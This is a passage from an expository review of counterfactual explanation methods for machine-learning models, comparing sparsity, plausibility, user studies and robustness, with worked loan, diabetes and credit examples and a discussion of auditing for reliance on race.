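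Kinjo defends the fixed weight by arguing that the constrained problem is often hard to solve and that λ has a natural meaning as the tolerance for missing the target. I find the second reason convincing only where a near miss has some value. An owner who wants £350,000 for a house may accept £345,000, but an applicant whose income is £800 short of the approval threshold gets no loan. When the target is a class or a one-sided range, such as a minimum price, a constraint matches the question better whenever a solver can handle it.

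*Optimal Counterfactual Explanations for Scorecard modelling* describes another method, which ranks the objectives by priority. The solver optimises the first objective, then optimises the second while letting the first get worse by no more than a set amount, and so on. The drawback is that each objective needs a separate optimisation.

This approach could handle the curved loan model, in which each extra pound of income helps less than the one before. The closest answer changes both income and debt and has a distance of 3 MADs, while changing income alone gives a distance of 3.10. A developer could rank approval first with no slack, distance second with 5% slack, and the number of changed features third. The solver would then choose the income-only answer. The developer still has to choose the slack, but "up to 5% farther for a simpler explanation" is easier to discuss with a lender than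 a value of λ.

### Returning a set of trade-offs

Dandl, Molnar and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Objective Counterfactual Explanations*, argue that nobody can sensibly choose the weights in advance. Their method, MOC, keeps four objectives separate:

- validity, as the absolute distance from the prediction to the target range;
- proximity, as the Gower distance to the original input;
- sparsity, as the number of changed features;
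- plausibility, as the Gower distance to the nearest real case in the data.

MOC searches for the Pareto set, which contains every candidate for which no other candidate is at least as good on all four objectives and better on at least one. It uses a genetic algorithm, NSGA-II, which starts with a population of altered inputs. Features with more influence on this prediction are more likely to start with a new value. In each generation, the algorithm combines candidates, changes some of their values at random, and resets a few features to their original values. It then ranks the candidates by how many others beat them, and favors those that differ most from the rest in scores and features. An optional penalty moves candidates that miss the target to the bottom of the ranking.

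Suppose the loan search had only the first two objectives and a target probability of at least 0.5. Among answers that change only income, the Pareto set would contain every rise from zero to £25,000 and nothing larger, because a larger rise adds distance without improving validity. MOC can therefore return many answers that the lender would refuse.

In the paper's credit example, a 22-year-old woman wanted to borrow 5,951 over 48 months, and the model gave her a 0.41 probability of being a good risk. MOC found 136 counterfactuals, of which 82 raised this probability to at least 0.5. All 82 shortened the loan, and 86% also changed the amount.

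An example from the diabetes data shows what the applicant, or whoever advises her, would have to choose between. A logistic regression gave a 48-year-old woman a 0.89 probability of diabetes, and the target was below 0.5. Her glucose reading was 120 and her body mass index 42.3. These are five of the answers:

| New values | Features changed | Distance to original | Distance to nearest real case |
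|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose 27.8 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Glucose 94.9, body mass index 15.4 | 2 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Glucose 3.3, 6.35 pregnancies instead of 11, age 41.6 | 3 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Glucose 79.8, body mass index 29.2, lower insulin and family-history score | 4 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| As above with slightly different values, plus age 44.4 | 5 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

The counterfactuals that change more features are closer to a real case. The sparsest one is also the closest to the original, but a glucose level of 27.8 would be a medical emergency, and nobody survives with 3.3. The plausibility objective allows such values because one similar record is enough for a good score, and this dataset records missing glucose measurements as 0. Dandl, Blesch and colleagues (2024), in *CountARFactuals*, point out that, in general, a counterfactual can be near one real case and still lie where data are scarce.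 They replaced the nearest-case distance with an estimate of data density, and the median correlation with true plausibility on synthetic data rose from 0.69 to 0.84.

In the 2020 benchmark on ten datasets, MOC found a better counterfactual on the four objectives for every valid one from DiCE. It did so for 31% to 100% of those from the integer-programming method of *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, whose counterfactuals were often closer to the original input. These comparisons favour MOC because they score every method on the objectives MOC optimises.

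A later benchmark by Dandl and colleagues compared MOC with NICE on six datasets. MOC's counterfactuals changed fewer features and were often closer to the original inputs, but NICE's were closer to real cases.

MOC postpones the weighting until a user chooses from the 82 counterfactuals it returned. The 2020 paper leaves open how users should make that choice.

### The penalised answer as the most probable one

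Kinjo keeps the single objective and interprets it as a probability distribution over possible counterfactuals:

probability of x' ∝ exp(−λℓ(f(x'), y') − d(x, x'))

The second term acts as a prior, which describes how probable each change is before the target is considered. The first term makes inputs that miss the target less probable. The exponential is largest where λℓ + d is smallest, so the most probable point, or mode, is the penalised counterfactual. Squared L2 corresponds to a normal prior and L1 to a Laplace prior, which has a sharp peak at no change. In this interpretation, the dead zone is the range of λ for which the loss is too weak to move the mode off that peak.

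Kinjo also proposes choosing other points from the distribution, such as its mean. Under L1, this generally loses sparsity. The distribution is continuous, so a change of exactly zero has zero probability, even though the distribution peaks there. For the loan, the prior makes a £1,000 cut in debt and a £1,000 rise equally probable. The cut brings the logit closer to the target on average, so it becomes more probable than the rise, and the mean change in debt is a cut. The same applies to every feature that affects the logit.

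| Squared error on the logit, λ = 1 | Income | Debt | Years in job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | +£17,200 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | +£10,300 | −£2,600 | +2.5 |

The calculation ignores limits, such as debt's minimum of zero. It gives the mean a logit of −0.41, so the lender would refuse both applications.

Kinjo's experiments compare four ways of choosing a counterfactual for regression models, mostly tree ensembles, with the 90th percentile of the outcomes as the target. One picks the candidate with the lowest average loss in the worst tenth of cases after small random errors in carrying out the change. Another minimises the penalised objective directly. The results on simulated data were:

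| Choice | Output loss, 2 features | Input distance, 2 features | Output loss, 10 features | Input distance, 10 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.65 | 0.50 | 1.01 | 0.93 |
| Mode, estimated from samples | 0.43 | 1.13 | 1.82 | 0.92 |
| Lowest worst-case loss | 0.12 | 1.33 | 0.04 | 3.25 |
| Direct minimisation | 0.01 | 1.16 | 0.02 | 1.47 |

The mean did badly with two features because the inputs that reach the target form a curved region with several separate parts, and the average of points in such a region can fall outside it. In theory the second and fourth rows should agree. They differ because the peak is estimated from a few thousand samples, which is much harder with ten features. When only the mode is needed, it is better to minimise the objective directly.

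Kinjo also used Google search data to explain monthly interest in the manga *One Piece* through searches for ten related terms. The mean again had a much larger average squared error from the target than the estimated mode (24.9 against 0.3). The worst-case rule was more robust to small errors than the mode, keeping the prediction close enough to the target 76% of the time against 46%, but its changes were about 65% larger.

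All these experiments used a squared Euclidean distance, so they don't test the L1 version or its sparsity. Three of the ten simulated features had no effect on the outcome, yet the sampled counterfactuals changed each of them by about 0.8 on average, which is the average size of a draw from the normal prior.

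## Whether sparse explanations are understandable, realistic and durable

Supporters of L1 expect a short message such as "Earn £25,000 more" to be easier to understand than a list of changes to income, debt and time in the job. Wachter and colleagues supported this with argument and their law-school and diabetes examples, but they did not test the explanations on readers. They also doubted that the smallest change is always the most helpful to know, because its relevance depends on whether a person can change the variable and how likely that change is.

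### Ratings and preferences

In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (March 2026), Liedeker, Ell and colleagues compared seven computed metrics with the opinions of 167 online participants. They trained classifiers on three datasets to predict whether a mushroom is poisonous (22 features), which of seven weight categories a person belongs to (16 features) and whether a patient has heart disease (13 features). They generated counterfactuals with Van Looveren and Klaise's prototype method and chose 85 valid ones with a wide spread of metric values: 30 for mushrooms, 30 for obesity and 25 for heart disease.

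Each participant saw 12 explanations, in tables that showed the original input beside the counterfactual and highlighted the changes. For each explanation, they answered five questions about whether the prediction was accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. Each explanation received about 24 sets of ratings. Answers to the five questions tended to be correlated, so the researchers also averaged them into a combined quality score.

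| Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Sparsity | Number of changed features |
| Proximity | L1 distance from the original input |
| Closeness | Average L1 distance to the five nearest training cases |
| Diversity | How unrelated the changed features are to one another |
| Oracle score | Whether two separately trained models both favour the target class |
| Trust score | How much nearer the counterfactual is to its new class than to any other |
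| Completeness | How much of the model's most important features the changes cover |

Over all 85 explanations, only the trust score correlated significantly with the combined score (0.31). The other six metrics, including the number of changes and the L1 distance, had correlations between −0.1 and 0.1. On the mushroom data, several metrics, including these two, correlated negatively with the ratings for detail and satisfaction and with the combined score (−0.38 to −0.64). On the obesity data, most correlations were positive, and those for diversity, trust score and completeness ranged from 0.37 to 0.52. No correlations were significant on the heart-disease data.

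Liedeker and colleagues interpret the mushroom result as a preference for fewer and smaller changes. But participants answered on a scale from 1 ("definitely yes") to 4 ("definitely no"), so higher numbers are worse ratings. Unless the researchers reversed the scores before computing the correlations, which the paper doesn't mention, the negative values mean that people gave *better* ratings to explanations with more changes.

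The averages in the mushroom study suggest that the printed scale, on which lower scores are better, is not reversed. Understandability has the lowest average of the five questions, 1.87, against 2.18 for satisfaction. On the printed scale, people rated the explanations better for understandability than for satisfaction, which is believable for a table with highlighted changes. On a reversed scale, understandability would be their worst quality. The ratings for detail also suggest that the scale is not reversed, because a reversal would mean people found explanations with fewer changes more sufficiently detailed. However, the trust score suggests a reversal, because without one, people gave worse ratings to counterfactuals that sat more firmly in their new class, which would be odd. The mushroom result therefore can't support either side until someone checks the original scores.

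The overall result doesn't have this problem, since a correlation near zero stays near zero when the scale is reversed. But opposite preferences in different datasets could still cancel out in it. The samples were also so small that, within one dataset, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it was at least 0.5. It computed 126 correlations within the datasets, and about six would pass the usual 5% test by chance. The explanations with more changes also changed different features, so the study can't isolate the effect of the number of changes.

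Combining metrics did not help much. The researchers tried to predict the ratings from each of the 127 possible combinations of the seven metrics, and scored the predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. Linear regression averaged −1.25, and random forests, the best of five kinds of model, averaged −0.47. For satisfaction with the heart-disease explanations, a random forest with three metrics reached 0.33, but that was the best of 127 attempts on 25 explanations, and adding more metrics made the predictions worse.

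In Williams, Katakkar and colleagues' survey for *Rethinking Distance Metrics for Counterfactual Explainability*, each participant compared 12 pairs of counterfactuals, picked the more satisfying one in each pair and wrote down why. The counterfactuals came from DiCE, from the researchers' own method, and from FACE, which moves through real cases until it finds one with the desired outcome.

On German credit data, participants gave more detail as the main reason for 28 of their 430 choices, and fewer changes for two. On income data, they cited more information or something similar for at least 40 of 573 choices, and fewer changes for eight. One participant rejected an explanation because it had "too few changes" to lift someone's income above $50,000. Most people gave other reasons, often that one particular feature seemed relevant. Participants showed no significant preference for any method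 on either dataset.

On the third dataset, an artificial one about lung cancer with only yes/no features, participants did prefer DiCE to FACE. Williams and colleagues suggest that smaller sets of changes were less likely to include something unwelcome, such as anxiety or peer pressure. None of the participants had to carry out the changes themselves. A longer list may look like better evidence to someone judging a decision about a stranger, but it is less attractive to a person who has to act on it.

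### What people learn

Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, used a game to measure whether people understood a model, which ratings don't show. In the game, 100 people acted as keepers of an alien zoo and had to discover which mix of five plants made their pack grow. Each player made 12 feeding choices. After every second choice, the game showed the player's recent choices and a change to each that would have worked better.

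One group saw the closest better choice. The other saw only better choices that occurred in the model's training data, which is how the researchers defined plausibility. The training data contained at most a third of the possible plant combinations, so the two kinds of counterfactual usually differed. Growth depended on an invented rule, so players had no useful prior knowledge. The second plant increased growth in proportion to its amount, but only if the player also fed one or two units of the fourth plant or at least four units of the fifth. Two of the plants had no effect.

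Players benefited more from the closest counterfactuals than from the plausible ones, although the researchers had expected the opposite. In the survey after the game, the two groups did not differ in how useful or understandable they found the explanations, so a study based only on ratings could have missed the difference in benefit.

Kuhl and colleagues suggest that people judge a counterfactual's plausibility by its similarity to what actually happened, so the closest ones may have seemed more plausible. Sparsity may also explain the result. The model was a decision tree with at most four levels of splits, and the closest counterfactual changes only the plants needed to reach a better leaf of the tree. A real training case may also differ in plants that have no effect, which would make the rule harder to discover. The experiment varied distance and realism together and did not control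 the number of changes, so it supports closeness more directly than sparsity.

However, according to *Improving Decision Sparsity* (Sun, Wang and Rudin, 2024), experiments by Delaney and colleagues (2023) indicate that people find the closest counterfactuals unnatural, because people have no intuition about inputs near a model's decision boundary. Delaney and colleagues used images, and everyone already knows what a clear 4 looks like, whereas the zookeepers had no such knowledge to draw on. Typical examples may therefore help people who know the subject, which is an assumption behind the case for confident targets, while small changes may help people who are learning a rule from scratch.

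### Counterfactuals that describe impossible people

Changing one feature can produce a person who could not exist. Sun and colleagues give the example of a 21-year-old with three years of credit history, whose application would succeed with 15 years. The explanation is sparse and true of the model, but it describes someone who first had credit at the age of six. It is also poor advice, because the applicant will be 33 by the time they have 15 years of credit history, and the model may give a different result at that age.

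Such explanations can arise when a method ignores how features go together. Sun and colleagues build on the sparse explanation value (SEV), which compares an applicant with a reference, a typical member of the other class. The SEV is the smallest number of the applicant's feature values that must be replaced with the reference's to change the decision. Each feature either keeps the applicant's value or takes the reference's, so a model with p features has 2ᵖ possible combinations.

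Suppose the average approved applicant at the invented lender has an income of £60,000, a debt of £5,000 and nine years in the job. Giving the refused applicant that income is enough for approval, so the SEV is 1. If the reference is instead a more similar approved applicant, with an income of £45,000, a debt of £3,000 and six years in the job, changing the income alone leaves the logit at −0.8. Also changing the debt raises it to 0.2, so the SEV is 2. The second reference is closer to the refused applicant overall, but its income is only £45,000, so changing the income alone is no longer enough for approval.

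Sun and colleagues propose three remedies. The first divides the approved cases into clusters and compares each applicant with the nearest cluster's centre. The second lets the reference move slightly if this reduces the number of changes. The third applies to decision trees and treats every approving leaf as a possible reference. They also prefer explanations that lie where approved cases are common, which they call credibility. An example from the FICO credit data shows the results for one applicant:

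| Reference | External risk score | Satisfactory accounts | Revolving burden | Accounts never delinquent | Features changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original input) | 69 | 10 | 117 | 90% | |
| Average case | 72.7 | 21.5 | 22.4 | 90% | 3 |
| Nearest cluster | 81 | 26 | 12 | 90% | 3 |
| Movable reference | 78 | 10 | 9 | 90% | 2 |
| Tree leaf | 69 | 10 | 117 | 100% | 1 |

The cluster version should bring the reference closer but make the explanation somewhat less sparse. For this applicant, it changes the same three features as the average case and moves each one farther. The tree version is the sparsest, and Sun and colleagues prove that it always finds the fewest changes for a single tree. One change is enough whenever a split on the applicant's path leads directly to an approval leaf. Here, that change is to a record with no delinquent accounts. The applicant can't go back and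 pay old bills on time, so the explanation is useless to them even if it resembles many approved people.

### Distances that follow the data

Williams and colleagues build realism into the input distance itself. They treat the original input and the counterfactual as two related draws from the same population, which they model as a normal distribution. The input distance becomes

(x' − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x' − m), where m = αx + (1 − α)μ

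Here μ is the average case and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how widely each feature varies and which features rise and fall together. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how closely the counterfactual should resemble the original. At α = 1, m is the original input, and at α = 0 it is the average case.

Age and length of credit history, for example, might have a correlation of 0.8. With both measured in standard deviations and α close to 1, lengthening the history by one standard deviation at the same age gives a distance of 1/(1 − 0.8²) = 2.78, while raising both by one standard deviation gives 2/(1 + 0.8) = 1.11. Under L1 with the same scaling, the distances would be 1 and 2. The new measure therefore favours changing both features, because people with long credit histories are usually older.

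This makes sparse answers unlikely. Correlated features tend to change together, and the distance is smooth, without the corners that keep features exactly unchanged under L1. If α is 0.9, m already lies a tenth of the way from the applicant to the average person, so the measure favours some change in every feature even before the target output is considered. A developer can still hold a feature such as race fixed by requiring a perfect correlation between its original and new values.

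Williams and colleagues replaced L2 with this distance in four methods and tested each on four datasets. In all 16 comparisons, more of the counterfactual's five nearest real neighbours had the desired outcome. The L2 distance from the original input rose in 15 comparisons, and the number of redundant changes rose in 12. Redundant changes are those that someone could undo one at a time without losing the target class.

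For the 2017 method, redundant changes fell from 4.9 to 3.9 on the Adult income data but rose from 1.8 to 6.9 on home-equity credit data. In the credit data, the main direction in which people differ is only weakly related to credit risk, so the search had to combine small changes in many other features. The gain in realism was sometimes modest. On the Adult data, the share of neighbours with the desired outcome rose from 6% to only 12%. The comparison was with L2, so the results don't show how much sparsity an L1 user would give up.

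Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020), in *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity*, give an example in which the realistic answer needs more changes than the sparse one. A 36-year-old borrower had made three payments 30 to 59 days late, none 60 to 89 days late and four more than 90 days late. The integer-programming method from *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* changed only two features, giving the borrower one fewer payment 30 to 59 days late and two more 60 to 89 days late. Growing Spheres, which looks for the closest answer in L2, changed all eight available features slightly and left the borrower with −0.13 property loans. The paper's own method, which searches among inputs that resemble the data, removed every late payment and made small changes to three other features.

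The advice to pay some bills later is absurd, but it may describe the model accurately. A search for the smallest change would add late payments only if they raised the score. An auditor would want to know that they do, and a method that returns only realistic borrowers would hide it. Realism matters most when the explanation serves as advice. In 2017, Wachter and colleagues suggested that an explanation could change income and career together to describe a realistic situation.

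### When the lender changes the model

An applicant may take two years to raise their income by £25,000, and the lender may have replaced its model by then. Several models often predict about equally well but disagree about individuals, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. Suppose a new model adds 0.078 to the logit for each £1,000 of income instead of 0.08 and is otherwise identical. The applicant who reached £55,000 now has a logit of −0.11 and is refused again. They would need about £1,400 more income to be approved.

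Pawelczyk and colleagues tested how often advice still works after such a change. Using the home-equity data and a second credit dataset, they generated counterfactuals for one model with each of the three methods in the late-payments example. They then checked the counterfactuals on up to 20 other linear models and 10 random forests, all with similar error rates. The methods they call "sparse" minimise distance or cost and may change many features.

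The method that stays near the data produced the most durable counterfactuals in nearly every comparison. It did slightly worse in one, when the model changed from random forests to a linear model on the home-equity data. The paper shows success rates only in plots, whose scales indicate large differences between tasks. On the second credit dataset, most counterfactuals remained valid when one linear model replaced another. On the home-equity data, the scale for changes from a linear model to random forests runs only from about 4% to 14%, so nearly all counterfactuals failed, whichever method produced them.

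The durable counterfactuals also required larger percentile shifts. In general, excluding unrealistic inputs can't reduce the distance to the nearest counterfactual. Pawelczyk and colleagues also state that requiring realism at most doubles this distance. Their proof takes the realistic input nearest to the unrestricted counterfactual and assumes that the model approves it. That assumption can fail, since the nearest realistic input may be the refused applicant's own, and the closest realistic input that the model approves may be much farther away.

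Whether changing few features makes an explanation more fragile depends on how the new model differs from the old one. Suppose each scaled sensitivity shifts a little while the applicant's own score stays the same. If the shifts are independent and equally large on average, the typical error in the counterfactual's logit is proportional to its L2 distance. The L1 answer for the loan relies on one estimated sensitivity and has an L2 distance of 2.50, against 1.86 for the L2 answer, so its typical error is about a third larger. But if every sensitivity shifts by the same amount in the worst possible direction, the error is proportional to the L1 distance, which is smaller for the L1 answer (2.50 against 3.10).

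### When the applicant's circumstances change

Even if the model stays the same, changes in a person's circumstances can prevent a counterfactual explanation from working. In *On the Robustness of Sparse Counterfactual Explanations to Adverse Perturbations*, Virgolin and Fracaros distinguish setbacks in the features an explanation changes from shifts in the features it keeps the same.

Any setback provably invalidates an optimal counterfactual. Suppose the closest counterfactual for the loan applicant is £55,000, but the applicant reaches only £54,000. If the lender approved that application, £54,000 would have been a closer counterfactual, so £55,000 could not have been the closest. The argument works for any distance that grows with the size of a change, so L2 counterfactuals are just as vulnerable. The fragility comes from stopping exactly at the decision boundary, however many features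 change.

An applicant can always recover from a setback in the feature they are changing by continuing in the same direction. Shifts in other features can be harder to reverse. If the applicant's debt rises by £1,000 while they are working towards the higher income, the logit falls by 0.2, and they must either earn another £2,500 or repay the new debt. They can't reverse a shift in inflation or age. An explanation that changes one feature out of twenty depends on the other nineteen staying the same, and the reader probably won't think about them.

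Virgolin and Fracaros tested random forests and neural networks on five datasets about credit, income, house prices, factory productivity and reoffending. They chose the possible disruptions themselves, such as savings that turn out 10% lower than planned or court delays of up to two years. For each counterfactual, they drew 100 random disruptions and calculated the total cost of reaching the intended values despite each one. Without protection against disruptions, the total cost was typically 5 to 10 times the original, and on the income data it exceeded 100 times.

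The direction of the result is more reliable than its size. The highest figures are hard to reconcile with the paper's definitions, which limit a setback to the size of the original change. Making up the lost ground therefore can't cost more than the original change did, and the total can't exceed twice the original cost, yet the factor of 100 is for setbacks. Larger ratios are possible for shifts in unchanged features, which have no such limit, but the calculation still assumes that the applicant returns to exactly the intended values, when a new search might find a lower-cost way to get approved.

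The researchers also searched for robust counterfactuals. To guard against setbacks, they chose the counterfactual that would require the least total change if the largest setback happened. This added almost no computing time. To guard against shifts in other features, they tested 64 random variations of each candidate and penalised candidates whose variations often fell outside the target class. This took longer and worked less reliably, with little or no benefit on the credit data. Before any setback or shift, the robust counterfactuals required between one and seven times as much change as the unprotected ones.

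The ordinary search seldom found robust explanations by chance. With random forests, the ordinary search and the search that allowed for setbacks gave nearly the same answer in 84% of cases on the house-price data, but in only 4% on the income data. When the second search had to allow for both kinds of disruption, their answers never matched on the income data.

A lender can make the loan explanation somewhat more durable by choosing a target beyond the approval threshold. An income of £60,000 instead of £55,000 gives a logit of 0.4, which would be enough to offset a £2,000 rise in debt or the small model change described above. The explanation still changes only one feature, but the applicant needs to earn another £5,000, and the lender should say that £55,000 would be enough today.

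### What an unmentioned feature means

A counterfactual that changes a person's race can show that the model depends on race. To check, one can restore the original race and keep any other changes. If the output changes, race affected it. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show whether the model depends on race, because changing another feature may have produced a counterfactual closer to the original input.

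Suppose the lender's model subtracts 1 from the logit for members of a group that includes half of all applicants. The loan applicant belongs to this group, and their logit of −2 already includes the penalty. With the corrected scaling for yes/no features, changing group adds 3.0 MADs to the input distance. Raising income alone closes the gap at a distance of 2.5 MADs, so the explanation is still £25,000 more income. The explanation would be the same however much of the gap came from the penalty. Someone outside the group with the same finances would need only £12,500 more, so half of the advised raise offsets the group penalty.

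Anyone who can run the model can easily test the effect of group directly by changing only the group and comparing the scores. Here the logit rises from −2 to −1, but the lender would still refuse the application. An auditor who saw only decisions would therefore miss the penalty for this applicant and would have to test people closer to the threshold.

Developers often forbid changes to race or age because people can't act on them. This is sensible for advice, but it prevents explanations from revealing that a model depends on those features. Williams and colleagues repeat a warning from *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that emphasising the easiest changes may conceal a model's reliance on characteristics people can't change. Separate explanations for applicants and auditors would avoid this conflict. Neither set would establish whether a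 feature such as postcode stands in for race in a model that doesn't take race as an input.

The usual response to these problems is to give several different counterfactuals. Wachter and colleagues recommended this in 2017 because a range of close alternatives may be more informative than the single closest one. Pawelczyk and colleagues reprint an example in which an applicant refused credit gets three options: cut the number of credit cards from five to three, reduce a debt from $3,250 to $1,000, or open a savings account and a retirement account. Each option is short, and the applicant can choose the one that suits them and still have two others if it becomes impossible.

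A second explanation for the loan applicant could be to clear the debt and spend four more years in the job, which shows that both features matter. A third could combine a change of group with £12,500 more income, which exposes the penalty. A similar set for the law students revealed an effect of race that the closest explanation did not show. But the reader now has five changes to consider instead of one, and the extra explanations also help anyone who wants to copy the model.

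A set of counterfactuals can still omit a feature that matters. To prove that a model never uses race, an auditor would have to show that changing race alone never changes the score, whatever the other features are. One case is enough for a linear model, because race has the same effect on everybody's logit. For other models, the auditor can change race in thousands of records and estimate how often it matters, but no number of counterfactuals for a single applicant can rule out that race matters for others.
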